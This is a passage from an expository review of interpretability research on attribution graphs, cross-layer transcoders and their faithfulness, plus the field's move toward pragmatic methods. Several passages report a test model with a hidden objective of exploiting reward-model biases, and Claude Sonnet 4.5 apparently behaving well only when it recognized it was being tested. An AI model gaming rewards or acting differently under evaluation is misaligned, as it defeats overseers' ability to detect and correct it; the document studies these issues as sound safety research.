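The replacement score therefore falls quickly as paths get longer. If every node on a path gets 80% of its input from sources other than errors, only 0.8 to the power *n* of the influence survives *n* steps. Shorter paths probably explain most of the CLT's advantage over ordinary transcoders. In the paper's example, a sentence from patent-office text, the CLT and ordinary transcoders had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). On a different prompt, about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. Combining these figures gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores. The fit is partly luck, since the prompts differ, but it suggests that path length matters much more than the difference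 in errors at each step.

Shorter paths are an improvement only if the model doesn't take the longer ones. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain entirely of Copenhagen latents, which the CLT merged into latents in the first layer. Merging repeated copies makes the graph easier to read. But the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which the two kinds reinforced each other, and the CLT's graph doesn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the original model does the same, the CLT is unfaithful to it. Researchers later built cases in which a CLT shows the wrong steps.

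Matching the original model's outputs more closely doesn't guarantee a better graph either. In a joint report on replications of the method, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe fine-tuning transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence improved from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

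None of these scores applies to the simplified diagrams that most readers see. Pruning a graph lowers its completeness because the removed nodes count as errors. In one acronym example, completeness was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes and 0.70 for a version with 55. The diagrams leave out still more, including necessary but dull parts such as latents that indicate a prompt is about mathematics, so Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score them. Neuronpedia, where people can make their own graphs, has versions of both scores that count only latents someone has put into a group. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to make such groups automatically and uses these versions of the scores.

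### Predicting the effect of a change

A replacement model can reproduce every activation of the original model on a prompt and still respond differently to the same perturbation. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for the degree to which the replacement model works by the same steps as the original, and they tested it by perturbing both models.

In one test, researchers switched off each latent in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how much the latents after it changed in the original model. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graph assigns to each pair of latents. The graphs therefore order the effects fairly well, but a rank correlation doesn't show whether they predict the size of the effects.

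Some of this agreement probably comes from how the tests were designed. The researchers kept attention fixed and held the MLP outputs in a range of layers at precomputed values. They acknowledge that a test then almost has to confirm a direct edge, because both measure the same linear effect. If a graph has edges from A to B, from B to C and from C to the output, suppressing A will lower B almost automatically. Changes in C and the output are more informative. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence, and the swap from Texas to California did change that output.

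The researchers usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They also often had to push latents to a negative multiple of their normal activation, not just to zero, before the output changed. They suspect that each experiment captures only part of a mechanism. Such tests can confirm the direction of an effect but are poor evidence about its size, and the paper calls this validation "very coarse".

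Arithmetic allows a more precise check because we can calculate what a change should do. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the rough size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as expected if it kept the rough size and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The separate paths seem to be real, but the account of what happens within them is less exact than the first result suggests.

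The remaining test compared the whole local replacement model with the original. The researchers made the same change to both, such as altering an early latent, and compared the effects at each later layer. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The directions of the effects diverged gradually, but their sizes could be very far off, possibly because the replacement model does not recalculate its normalization.

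Larger CLTs did not fix this. Adding latents improved reconstruction, next-token agreement and the graph scores, but the largest CLTs were slightly less faithful under perturbation. The paper concedes that these results seem at odds with the success of its case studies. The case studies may have succeeded partly because they test groups of latents and look mainly at the direction of the effect, which is an easier standard to meet.

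### The limits Anthropic published

The most basic limit comes from holding attention fixed. A graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this limit makes their graphs "essentially useless". For example, they gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to latents that respond to text after "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the selection happened through attention. In a separate investigation, the researchers found three latents that seem to mark correct answers and affect the choice, but they could only conjecture about the rest.

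A simpler example in the paper is a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows only that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. Older methods could explain why attention returned to that word, so the paper acknowledges that people might see its graph as a step backwards.

Error nodes can also hide the part of the computation that researchers want to understand. In one test, a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell what had activated the refusal latents. The CLT had probably learned little about text this unusual. This gap is worrying for safety work because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text.

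A graph also includes only active latents, but a latent can matter because something has kept it inactive. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, and latents for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing that these latents would otherwise have been active. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This works for someone who already suspects what is missing, but there are tens of millions of inactive latents to search.

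CLTs also inherit feature splitting from SAEs. The authors wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no latent that was active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" latent would be. The latents also became narrower as the CLT grew. The authors get around this by grouping latents by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information. They also tried clustering the latents automatically, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

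The groups are only as accurate as the labels. For arithmetic, the researchers could check the labels by plotting each latent's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The plots showed that they had made "numerous mistakes" when labelling from text examples alone. For example, they had thought a latent represented sums that end in 5, when it represented adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They ask how much worse this must be for something like refusal, where nobody can list all the possible inputs.

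Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published cases as successes and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They present the cases as evidence that a mechanism operates somewhere, not that it is typical. In their best-known example, Haiku writes a line of verse to rhyme with "grab it". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" are active before the line begins, and suppressing the "rabbit" latents can make Haiku end the line with "habit" instead. They interpret this as planning, but found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the CLT had missed them in the other half or Haiku had not planned.

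### Doubts from outside Anthropic

People outside Anthropic raised several doubts that the papers had largely anticipated. The DeepMind team probably knew about the new method when it published its pessimistic view of transcoders the day before the papers came out. Ameisen and colleagues thank Smith, Rajamanoharan, Nanda and Conmy, who co-wrote the DeepMind post, and Marks and McGrath, who joined the argument on X, for reviewing an early version of their paper. The paper also lists the faults that people had found in SAEs, including feature absorption and poor results in classification and steering, but Ameisen and colleagues still thought the latents were interpretable enough to be worth tracing.

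On X, Conmy questioned whether SAEs would contribute anything to safety that other methods could not. The most relevant case study used the model from Marks's auditing game, whose hidden objective is to earn high scores by exploiting known biases in the systems that rate its answers. Lindsey and colleagues found a latent for these biases that was active in all 100 of their test conversations, whatever the subject. They suppressed this latent and related ones at a point where the model was about to add an unrequested verse to a poem, which the biases reward. The probability of the extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%. This shows that the latents affect this behaviour, but the researchers already knew the objective, so it doesn't show that a graph would have revealed it or that no simpler method could have.

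Researchers could soon check the method without access to Anthropic's models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) presented *circuit-tracer*, a public library for making the graphs, and Goodfire and EleutherAI wrote their own versions. The joint report, written by people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Decode, Goodfire and EleutherAI, confirms many of the original findings in small open models. Gemma 2 2B, for instance, also gets from Dallas to Austin through Texas, as well as by shortcuts. In a chapter of the report, Jack Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath argue that existing tools, though imperfect, can now answer many important questions. This view is more favourable than the DeepMind post's, but the report is not an independent verdict, since Anthropic researchers wrote part of it.

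The same report says that in many cases error nodes are "simply too prevalent" to trace the important paths, so the problem with the scrambled request also affects other prompts and models. It also describes the graphs as "execution traces", which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Ameisen and colleagues had conceded that each of their graphs is valid only for a single prompt, and wrote that the field should aim for connections that hold on every prompt. They had also tried to read the CLT's weights without reference to a prompt, which worked for arithmetic but mostly gave connections that were hard to understand. Many strong weights link latents that never fire together, so those weights have no effect on real text.

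According to the joint report, transcoders can "shatter" a structure that the model represents as a whole. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, while attribution graphs of the same task show separate latents for particular combinations of digits. *Circuit Tracing* discusses their work and treats the two accounts as complementary, but acknowledges that its latents may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation and that some may be artifacts. The joint report goes further, concluding that a transcoder can match a model's inputs and outputs on many prompts and still misrepresent how the model organizes what it has learned.

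## Can an attribution graph show the wrong mechanism?

An attribution graph can be wrong even if the transcoder behind it makes no errors. Ameisen and colleagues warned in March 2025 that a cross-layer transcoder could reconstruct its training data perfectly and still have learned a different function from the original model, so it might go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. They hoped that varied training data and the need to match every layer's output, not only the final one, would make this less likely, but they could not guarantee it. Nobody knows the true mechanisms of a commercial language model, so the clearest tests use tiny models whose mechanism the researchers chose.

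### A transcoder that memorizes

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, argues that researchers underestimated how much changed when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes a state, and if its latents are understandable and add up to the activation, the description may be awkward but won't mislead anyone about what the activation contains. A transcoder imitates a computation, and different computations can give the same results, as different sorting algorithms do.

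The model in the note takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. Two ReLU neurons per number do this exactly:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Olah trained a transcoder on inputs in which each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1, and it found this solution. He then made one particular input, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), recur in the training data. When *p* made up 5% of the data, the transcoder developed a latent that contributes

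$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. Take λ = 1 and *b* = 2 as an example. On the repeated input, *p* · *x* is 3, so the latent has an activation of 1 and outputs *p*. If only one or two of the first three numbers are present, the latent stays off. The original model has no special treatment of *p*, so the transcoder has memorized something that the model did not.

The sparsity penalty encourages memorization because the memorized answer needs only one active latent on the repeated input, instead of the three that the true mechanism needs. Olah found that memorizing latents formed only with both repetition and the penalty, and that the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty determined whether they formed.

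The transcoder benefits only if its three ordinary latents also stay off when *p* appears, and in the experiment their directions had tilted to do this. Suppose the latent for the first number computes $x_1 - 0.6x_2 - 0.6x_3$, and the other two do the same with the numbers swapped. On *p*, each latent gets −0.2 and stays off. On (1, 0, 0), the first gets 1, which is correct. But on (1, 1, 0), the transcoder outputs (0.4, 0.4, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). If such inputs are rare in training, this error adds little to the training loss.

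The tampering also shows in how the transcoder responds to small changes. If $x_2$ falls from 1 to 0.9 in the repeated input, the true output is (1, 0.9, 1). The memorizing latent drops to 0.9 as a whole, so the transcoder in this example outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). A layer's Jacobian records all these responses: it is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Olah therefore added a term to the loss that penalizes differences between the two Jacobians,

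$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|^2,$$

where the bars mean the sum of the squared entries. Computing this in full would be extremely expensive, but one can estimate it by nudging the input in random directions and comparing the responses. With the extra term, the memorizing latent disappeared, although the latents for the three numbers stayed slightly tilted.

This "Jacobian matching" has limits. A transcoder can artificially improve the match by using barely active latents with large weights, which change the Jacobian but hardly reduce sparsity. A perfect match may also be undesirable if the model stores its features in superposition. When a feature is spread over ten neurons, activating it also produces nine small effects that belong to other features sharing those neurons, and a readable transcoder should leave these out. The note is, by its own description, very preliminary,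 and it reports no test of the remedy on a language model.

Olah also argues that a transcoder can't differ very much from the model's mechanism, because it replaces one layer at a time and must produce the right state after each. A sorting program that had to match another's memory after every step would probably have to use the same algorithm. The argument is weaker for a CLT, because one of its latents can write past several layers at once.

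### Two steps rewritten as one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* exploits this weakness. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning lists the paper on its website. Georg Lange and his colleagues also described the work on LessWrong, where they said it came from a one-week research sprint.

They built a model by hand that computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*). Each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first MLP layer has four neurons:

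$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If *a* is 1 and *b* is −1, then *e* is 1. If *a* and *b* are equal, both *e* and *f* are 0. The second layer has a single neuron:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

This is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. The model therefore works in two steps, and each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so the dependencies between the values are known exactly.

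The researchers trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reconstructed the output of both layers perfectly and never activated a second-layer latent. Eight first-layer latents produced the entire reconstruction, working as a lookup table. Four corresponded to the four input combinations that make the whole expression true. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and canceled the errors that would otherwise result.

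A graph drawn from this CLT would show the inputs leading directly to *i*, with *e*, *f*, *g* and *h* as by-products that affect nothing. In the original model, the inputs affect *i* only through those four values, and removing the second-layer neuron leaves nothing to write the answer. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same task reconstructed the model just as well as the CLT did, and their second-layer latent read only the four intermediate values, as the real neuron does.

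It may seem odd that one layer can do the work of two. But the latent

$$\text{ReLU}\big((a-b)+(c-d)-3\big)$$

is 1 when *a* and *c* are 1 and *b* and *d* are −1, and 0 on the other 15 inputs. Three more latents with the signs changed cover the other true cases, and together they give the correct *i* without any intermediate step. (The trained CLT reached the same result by a more roundabout combination.)

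The shortcut incurs a small penalty because of how the CLT's loss counts activity. The penalty on a latent depends on the length of the vector formed by joining its decoder vectors for all layers. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 and writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. The joined vector has length √4 = 2. If four latents with the same activation each write a vector of length 1 to one layer, their lengths add up to 4. The tanh function widens the gap. If its constant *c* is 1, the penalty is tanh 2, or about 0.96, for the single latent and 4 tanh 1, or about 3.05, for the four. A TopK CLT limits only how many latents are active, so the extra decoder vectors add no penalty. The loss rewards accuracy and sparsity, but has no term that rewards keeping the intermediate steps.

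Shallow networks usually need many more units than deep ones to compute the same thing, which should limit such shortcuts. For example, ten XORs joined by AND are true for 2¹⁰ = 1,024 input combinations, and a table would need a latent for each, while the two-step circuit needs 21 neurons. But the penalty applies to active latents, and a CLT can have millions of inactive ones on a given token. The researchers acknowledge that the tables may still become too large in realistic settings, and a CLT would then have to learn something more like the real steps.

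Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic had already written, in discussing the Copenhagen example, that a CLT's causal structure differs from the original model's, which raises the risk of unfaithfulness. Their reason for accepting that risk was that in a long chain of per-layer latents, a single missing latent can make it impossible to trace the path further back. Joshua Batson, their paper's corresponding author, gave feedback on the XOR work, as did Michael Hanna of the *circuit-tracer* library, so this dispute was largely among people who use the same tools.

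Merging is legitimate when several layers build up the same feature, but wrong when one layer computes something that a later layer turns into something else. The proposed test is to break the connection between the layers in the original model. The behaviour should survive if the layers were only reinforcing the same feature, and fail if the later layer depends on the earlier one's result.

### Early layers in GPT-2 and Gemma

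Lange and his colleagues had no known true circuit in a language model to check against, so they tested two predictions. If CLTs collapse several steps into one, their early latents should be unusually active, and their graphs should depend heavily on early layers.

To test the first prediction, they trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens, 10,000 latents per layer and an average of 12 to 15 active latents per layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as its later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. They trained all the per-layer transcoders jointly, with one summed loss, so the difference probably comes from the CLT's cross-layer connections rather than from a property of GPT-2's early activations.

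For the second, they used Gemma 2 2B with existing public transcoders of both kinds. The prompts were a mixture of memorized text, sentences they wrote themselves and passages from the internet. (The number of prompts is 60 in the text but 45 in a caption.) For each graph, they added up the positive contributions to the most likely next token, layer by layer. With per-layer transcoders, the total grew roughly in a straight line. With the CLT, nearly all of it came from the first two layers.

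Both predictions held, but a faithful CLT would also shift activity towards early layers to some extent, because it is meant to represent a lasting feature once, where it first appears, instead of again in every layer. Either this or skipped steps could explain the GPT-2 result. The Gemma result is more extreme, and it would be surprising if the first two layers of a 26-layer model did nearly all the computation. However, the two kinds of Gemma transcoder came from different developers, so some of the contrast may come from how they were trained.

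The researchers had become suspicious of CLTs through everyday use. Results that seemed reliable with per-layer transcoders often did not appear with CLTs, and steering with CLT latents was harder than they had expected.

### Two accounts of a software licence

Their most detailed example is the MIT License, a short text that accompanies much free software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma predicts "sell" with near certainty. The question is whether it has only memorized the sentence or also uses general rules of grammar.

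The per-layer graph suggests that the model uses both. One group of late latents promotes forms of the word "sell". Another responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes verbs in that form, so together the two groups single out "sell". The first group depends on the "and/or" construction and on signs that the text is a software licence, while the second depends on the earlier verbs in the list. The graph also has direct connections from words specific to this licence, which might be additional memorization.

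The CLT's graph has a latent for "sell" words too, and another that fires on the commas in this particular list. But these connect mostly to latents in the first two layers that identify single tokens or are active nearly everywhere. Someone who saw only this graph would conclude that Gemma had memorized the text and made little use of grammar. The researchers searched the graph for a counterpart to the present-tense latents and found none.

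To test whether those latents represent something general, they had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The latents fired where expected in 11 of the first 20 prompts and in none of the second 20. Weakening them changed Gemma's prediction from "sell" to "selling". On an invented licence, which Gemma can't have memorized, weakening them similarly moved its prediction towards words such as "publishing" and "printing".

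This is fairly good evidence that Gemma represents the verb form and that the CLT has no latent for it. It is weaker evidence about how Gemma completes the real licence, because pushing activations along a direction can change the output even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction for the task, and because the latents missed 9 of the 20 lists. The researchers acknowledge that Gemma might use a shallow lookup. If so, the CLT would be right and the extra structure would be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

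### Does it matter if the predictions are right?

One commenter on LessWrong cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on new kinds of input, and suggested giving the XOR model values other than +1 and −1. Lange liked the test but thought faithfulness required more than correct predictions. For example, two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. An explanation of how one works would be wrong about the other, even though their answers would always match.

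The XOR task shows how much these standards can differ. The hand-written shortcut above gives the same *i* as the original model for every input between −1 and 1, not only the 16 used in training. It differs only outside that range. For example, when *a* = 2, *b* = −1 and *c* = *d* = 1, the original outputs 1 and the shortcut outputs 0. The trained CLT uses a different combination of latents and might fail closer to the training inputs, but matching the original on a wide range of new inputs would not prove that it used the same steps.

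Getting the steps right also matters in practice. Setting *e* to zero inside the original model can change the answer, but a graph in which *e* has no influence predicts no change. This kind of error therefore matters to anyone who plans to edit or monitor the model's internal states, even if they judge graphs only by their predictions. For someone who wants only to forecast the model's answers, the commenter's narrower standard seems reasonable.

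Another commenter thought that one layer could solve the XOR task anyway, and asked whether the discrepancy mattered. Lange answered that the original model uses two separate steps, so no one-step account of it is faithful, and that the point of a CLT is to teach people how the model solved the task. The same commenter found the concentration in early layers compelling but doubted the licence example, because the CLT could simply have missed one latent. Lange replied that his claim was that CLTs miss middle-layer latents, and that the loss makes these omissions systematic. He and his colleagues were working on more cases. The commenter's doubt is reasonable, because any CLT of limited size will lack some latents for ordinary reasons. Lange's theory also predicts a missing latent, so a single case is little help in telling the two causes apart.

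### A proposed fix

The researchers thought the most promising remedy was to penalize each layer separately. If the penalty added up the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors, a latent that wrote to four layers would have a total length of 4 instead of 2, the same as four separate latents.

They had not tried it, but a reader had experimented with something similar while training CLTs for Qwen 3, a family of open models. The change made little difference to how active latents were spread over the layers, but the decoder vectors varied more in length, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set. The reader suggested adding another term to penalize the vectors' length directly.

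The tanh may explain part of this disappointing result. With *c* = 1, raising the combined length from 2 to 4 raises the latent's penalty only from 0.96 to 0.999, still far below the 3.05 for four latents. With *c* = 0.1, the same change would matter much more, raising the penalty from 0.20 to 0.38, compared with 0.40 for four latents. An informal trial on one family of models doesn't rule out the remedy, but it suggests that changing the length formula alone is not enough.

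Another option is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, which would still permit short skips. In a model with 80 layers, a limit of five layers per latent would cut the number of separate decoders from over 3,000 to about 400 and greatly reduce the compute needed for training. The researchers also suggest rewarding latents whose activity follows that of the real neurons in each layer, or penalizing large differences in activity between layers, though such a penalty could force a CLT to create spurious latents for a layer that does very little. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a later proposal for dividing a limited number of active latents among a transcoder's layers, cites the LessWrong post.

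### What other groups reproduced

In their August 2025 joint report on replications, Lindsey and colleagues had already asked what a CLT's cross-layer connections correspond to in the original model. Besides the Dallas example, they describe some cases where the mechanism looks sensible and others where it is hard to tell whether the oddities come from the model or the transcoder.

One of the clearer results comes from Hanna and Mueller, who studied how a small Llama model reads "Because the suspect changed the file". The sentence could continue with "he was arrested", which makes "the file" the object of "changed", or with "was discarded", which makes it the subject of the next clause. They found latents that track where a clause ends, and changing these latents altered how the model continued the sentence.

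GPT-2 tends to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11, and Hanna and other colleagues had previously worked out how. When Goodfire replicated that study, its CLT found relevant latents without special preparation. Some promoted large numbers whatever the starting year. Another was active only for years ending in a number close to 11, and promoted larger numbers while suppressing smaller ones. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. The overall picture differed from the earlier account, mainly because many latents applied to such narrow ranges. The joint report says this is probably a result of training for sparsity, which also produced the lookup table in the XOR model. Comparing graphs for many different years might recover the more general mechanism.

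Rhymes raise a similar doubt. To find a word that rhymes with "bent", models seem to combine latents for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es" with latents for the rhyme itself. The report leaves open whether the model chooses a rhyme by combining rough cues like these or the transcoder split a single, cleaner feature. The clearest mismatch with earlier work is still addition, where transcoders did not recover the helix that work had found.

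The report also compared types of transcoder on GPT-2 and found that CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders, even with the same number of parameters. But the replacement score counts only what is lost to error nodes, so it can't show that a CLT has skipped a step. The CLT in the XOR model makes no errors and would get a perfect 1, as would the per-layer transcoders that found the true steps. When reconstruction is imperfect, the score even favours short paths.

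The same applies to more recent figures. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report in *CLT-Forge* a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 for CLTs on GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. These are good results for a public tool and mean that fairly little of the computation is left to error nodes, but they don't show that the latents are connected in the right order. Draye and colleagues also note that few published studies have applied CLTs so far, naming only the GPT-2 replication and an analysis of multilingual models, so researchers have had little opportunity to find out how often the problem arises in practice.

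### From matching behaviour to matching mechanism

The philosophers Šekrst and Geld make the objection in more general terms in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). The paper is mainly about a newer method that describes activations in plain English, but it begins with attribution graphs. They compare the replacement model to a model organism in biology, such as a mouse that stands in for a human patient. Findings about the substitute apply to the original only if the two are alike in the relevant way. They write that a CLT counts as faithful if its outputs match the original's. But two different mechanisms could produce the same outputs in the tests, and they would then count as equally faithful.

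This criticism is slightly unfair to Ameisen and colleagues, who also compared how the replacement model and the original respond to changes, and who explicitly denied that an exact match proves a shared mechanism. The logical point is still correct, and the XOR model is a concrete example.

Šekrst and Geld also give the best reply. In the Dallas experiment, the researchers swapped Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, so the answer "Sacramento" came from Haiku and not from the CLT. If the CLT had badly misrepresented Haiku's computation, its graph would tend to predict effects that fail to appear. The check is therefore partly independent of the CLT. Šekrst and Geld add that it reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the researchers still use the CLT's latents to choose what to change. The check also takes a lot of human work for every prompt.

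How much an intervention proves depends on which part of the graph it tests. Suppose a graph drawn from the XOR model's CLT shows a first-layer latent leading directly to *i*. A researcher could test this by subtracting what the latent writes from the original model's activations. That would remove the intermediate values that the second layer needs, and *i* would fall to zero, as the graph predicts. The experiment would confirm that the latent's contribution matters for the answer, but it wouldn't show that the graph had left out a step. Only changing the step itself would reveal the omission, and a researcher relying on the graph would have no reason to try that.

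The Dallas result is stronger than this, because the researchers intervened on the intermediate step. CLTs also seem biased towards leaving steps out, so the Texas step's appearance in the graph is evidence that it is real. The graph's other path, which runs from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas, is more doubtful. Haiku may really have this shortcut, or the CLT may have left out an intermediate step.

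## How researchers' expectations changed, 2024 to 2026

On 5 August 2024 Christopher Potts, the Stanford researcher who later co-wrote AxBench, wrote on X that "the rapid convergence around SAEs seems premature". He saw no record of successes that justified focusing on SAEs and neglecting other methods. Golden Gate Claude had appeared less than three months earlier. Potts has since recalled that people in this period said "mech interp" when they meant SAEs, which he compares to saying "carpentry" and meaning hammers. Junior researchers were baffled when he suggested that another tool might suit some problems better.

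Potts also thought the theory behind SAEs was too weak to make up for the missing experiments, because even a perfect reconstruction would not show which latents are the right ones. He argued that the field should have spread its effort over several methods. He had an interest in saying this because he works on one of the alternatives, but he described the evidence fairly, since Templeton and colleagues had not claimed a practical use either.

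### Casper's ten predictions

Stephen Casper, who wrote a series of posts on interpretability for engineers, had similar doubts. On 5 May 2024, about two weeks before Anthropic published its paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, he listed ten things that the company's next SAE paper might achieve and gave each a probability. When the paper came out, Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, judged that it had achieved three of them, which were the only ones he had given more than a 50% chance. He counted the safety-related latents as a proof of concept for a useful kind of task. But Anthropic had not shown that SAEs could compete with other methods at finding and removing a harmful behaviour.

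He also gave the paper a score. A prediction with probability *p* earned 1 − *p* points if the paper met it and −*p* if it didn't, and the total was −0.74. The sum simplifies to

$$\text{score} = (\text{number met}) - \sum_i p_i,$$

so his probabilities must have added up to 3.74. He had expected the paper to meet between three and four predictions, and it met three. Casper wrote that the paper "underperformed" his expectations, but this is a small shortfall. Suppose he had given each of the three successes a 90% chance and each of the others 15%. If the outcomes were independent, luck alone would typically move the number of successes by about one. The pattern of hits and misses is more informative than the score, because Anthropic had done the demonstrations and none of the competitive tests.

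Casper wanted researchers to choose a set of changes to a model in advance, make them with an SAE, and compare the results with those of fine-tuning, ordinary steering and other methods. He conceded that a fair comparison would be difficult because an SAE needs so much compute before anyone can use it. Eight months later, AxBench made roughly the comparison he had asked for.

Casper's harshest remark was that he had begun to wonder whether Anthropic's interpretability research was "safety washing", meaning work that earns a company credit for safety without making its products safer. He objected to sweeping claims, the lack of peer review and the promotion of each paper. Some readers found this too strong. One replied that it was important to know whether SAEs worked on large models, and that independent researchers could run Casper's other tests but couldn't test this.

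### Hopes and doubts before March 2025

Anthropic's researchers were more optimistic. When the paper came out, Chris Olah, who led the interpretability team, told the *New York Times* that many challenges remained, but "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". He did not present interpretability as nearly solved, and two months later he published a note called "The Next Five Hurdles" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024).

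The first SAE results had also impressed some sceptics. One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a debate on LessWrong, argued that existing work explained too little of what models do to be close to useful, but had become somewhat more hopeful because of the SAE results.

At least one researcher changed course before AxBench and the DeepMind post came out. On 30 December 2024, Tan (2024) announced in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* that he would do more empirical work on high-level questions, such as what goals and beliefs a model has. He cared about low-level mechanisms only if the findings would help answer such questions.

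### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

The DeepMind team's March 2025 decision concerned SAEs, but the team's leader, Neel Nanda, was also losing confidence in a larger goal. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him on a podcast that July, wrote in his introduction that the most ambitious vision of the field Nanda had once dreamed of was "probably dead". On 1 December the team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now worked on specific safety problems, using whatever method solved them.

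The essay mainly recommends checking research against a "proxy task", a problem in today's models on which success would be real evidence of progress towards a safety goal. One example is Marks's auditing game, which stands in for the search for hidden goals in future systems. The team also recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting, probes or reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and developing a new technique only if these fail.

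The team's main cautionary tale is its own experience with SAEs. It spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how well an SAE reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. The team came to think that nobody could interpret this number. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but seemed unrealistic, and they did not know what a smaller error would make possible. They had hoped SAEs would provide an interpretable representation of any activation, but they say that in the six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper they learned little about whether this was possible. They learned far more once they tested SAEs on tasks such as detecting harmful requests.

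The DeepMind researchers' leading example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and behaved well when it recognized one. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. The DeepMind researchers write that in 2024 they would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the same case to argue for simple methods.

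The 8% figure calls for caution because the vector might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, and so caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. The researchers mention this possibility but don't think it happened here.

The example also fits the DeepMind researchers' advice imperfectly. Lindsey told them that his team of five usually starts from a question it finds interesting, tries many things, and uses objective tasks mainly as a check at the end. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The DeepMind researchers reply that the Anthropic team has unusually good judgment and early access to new models, which offer plenty to discover. They advise most other researchers to limit open exploration, ideally to about two weeks, and then look for a task that confirms what they have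 found.

The researchers' reasons for abandoning full reverse-engineering went beyond SAEs. Models now work through long chains of reasoning and use external tools, which makes their behaviour much harder to trace than a single prediction. Disabling one part of a model often doesn't reveal what that part normally does, because other parts compensate. The researchers also saw no sign that the reconstruction error of SAEs and similar methods would go away. They still described full reverse-engineering as one bet among several, but wanted it judged by its results on tasks, like any other approach.

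### The case for full understanding

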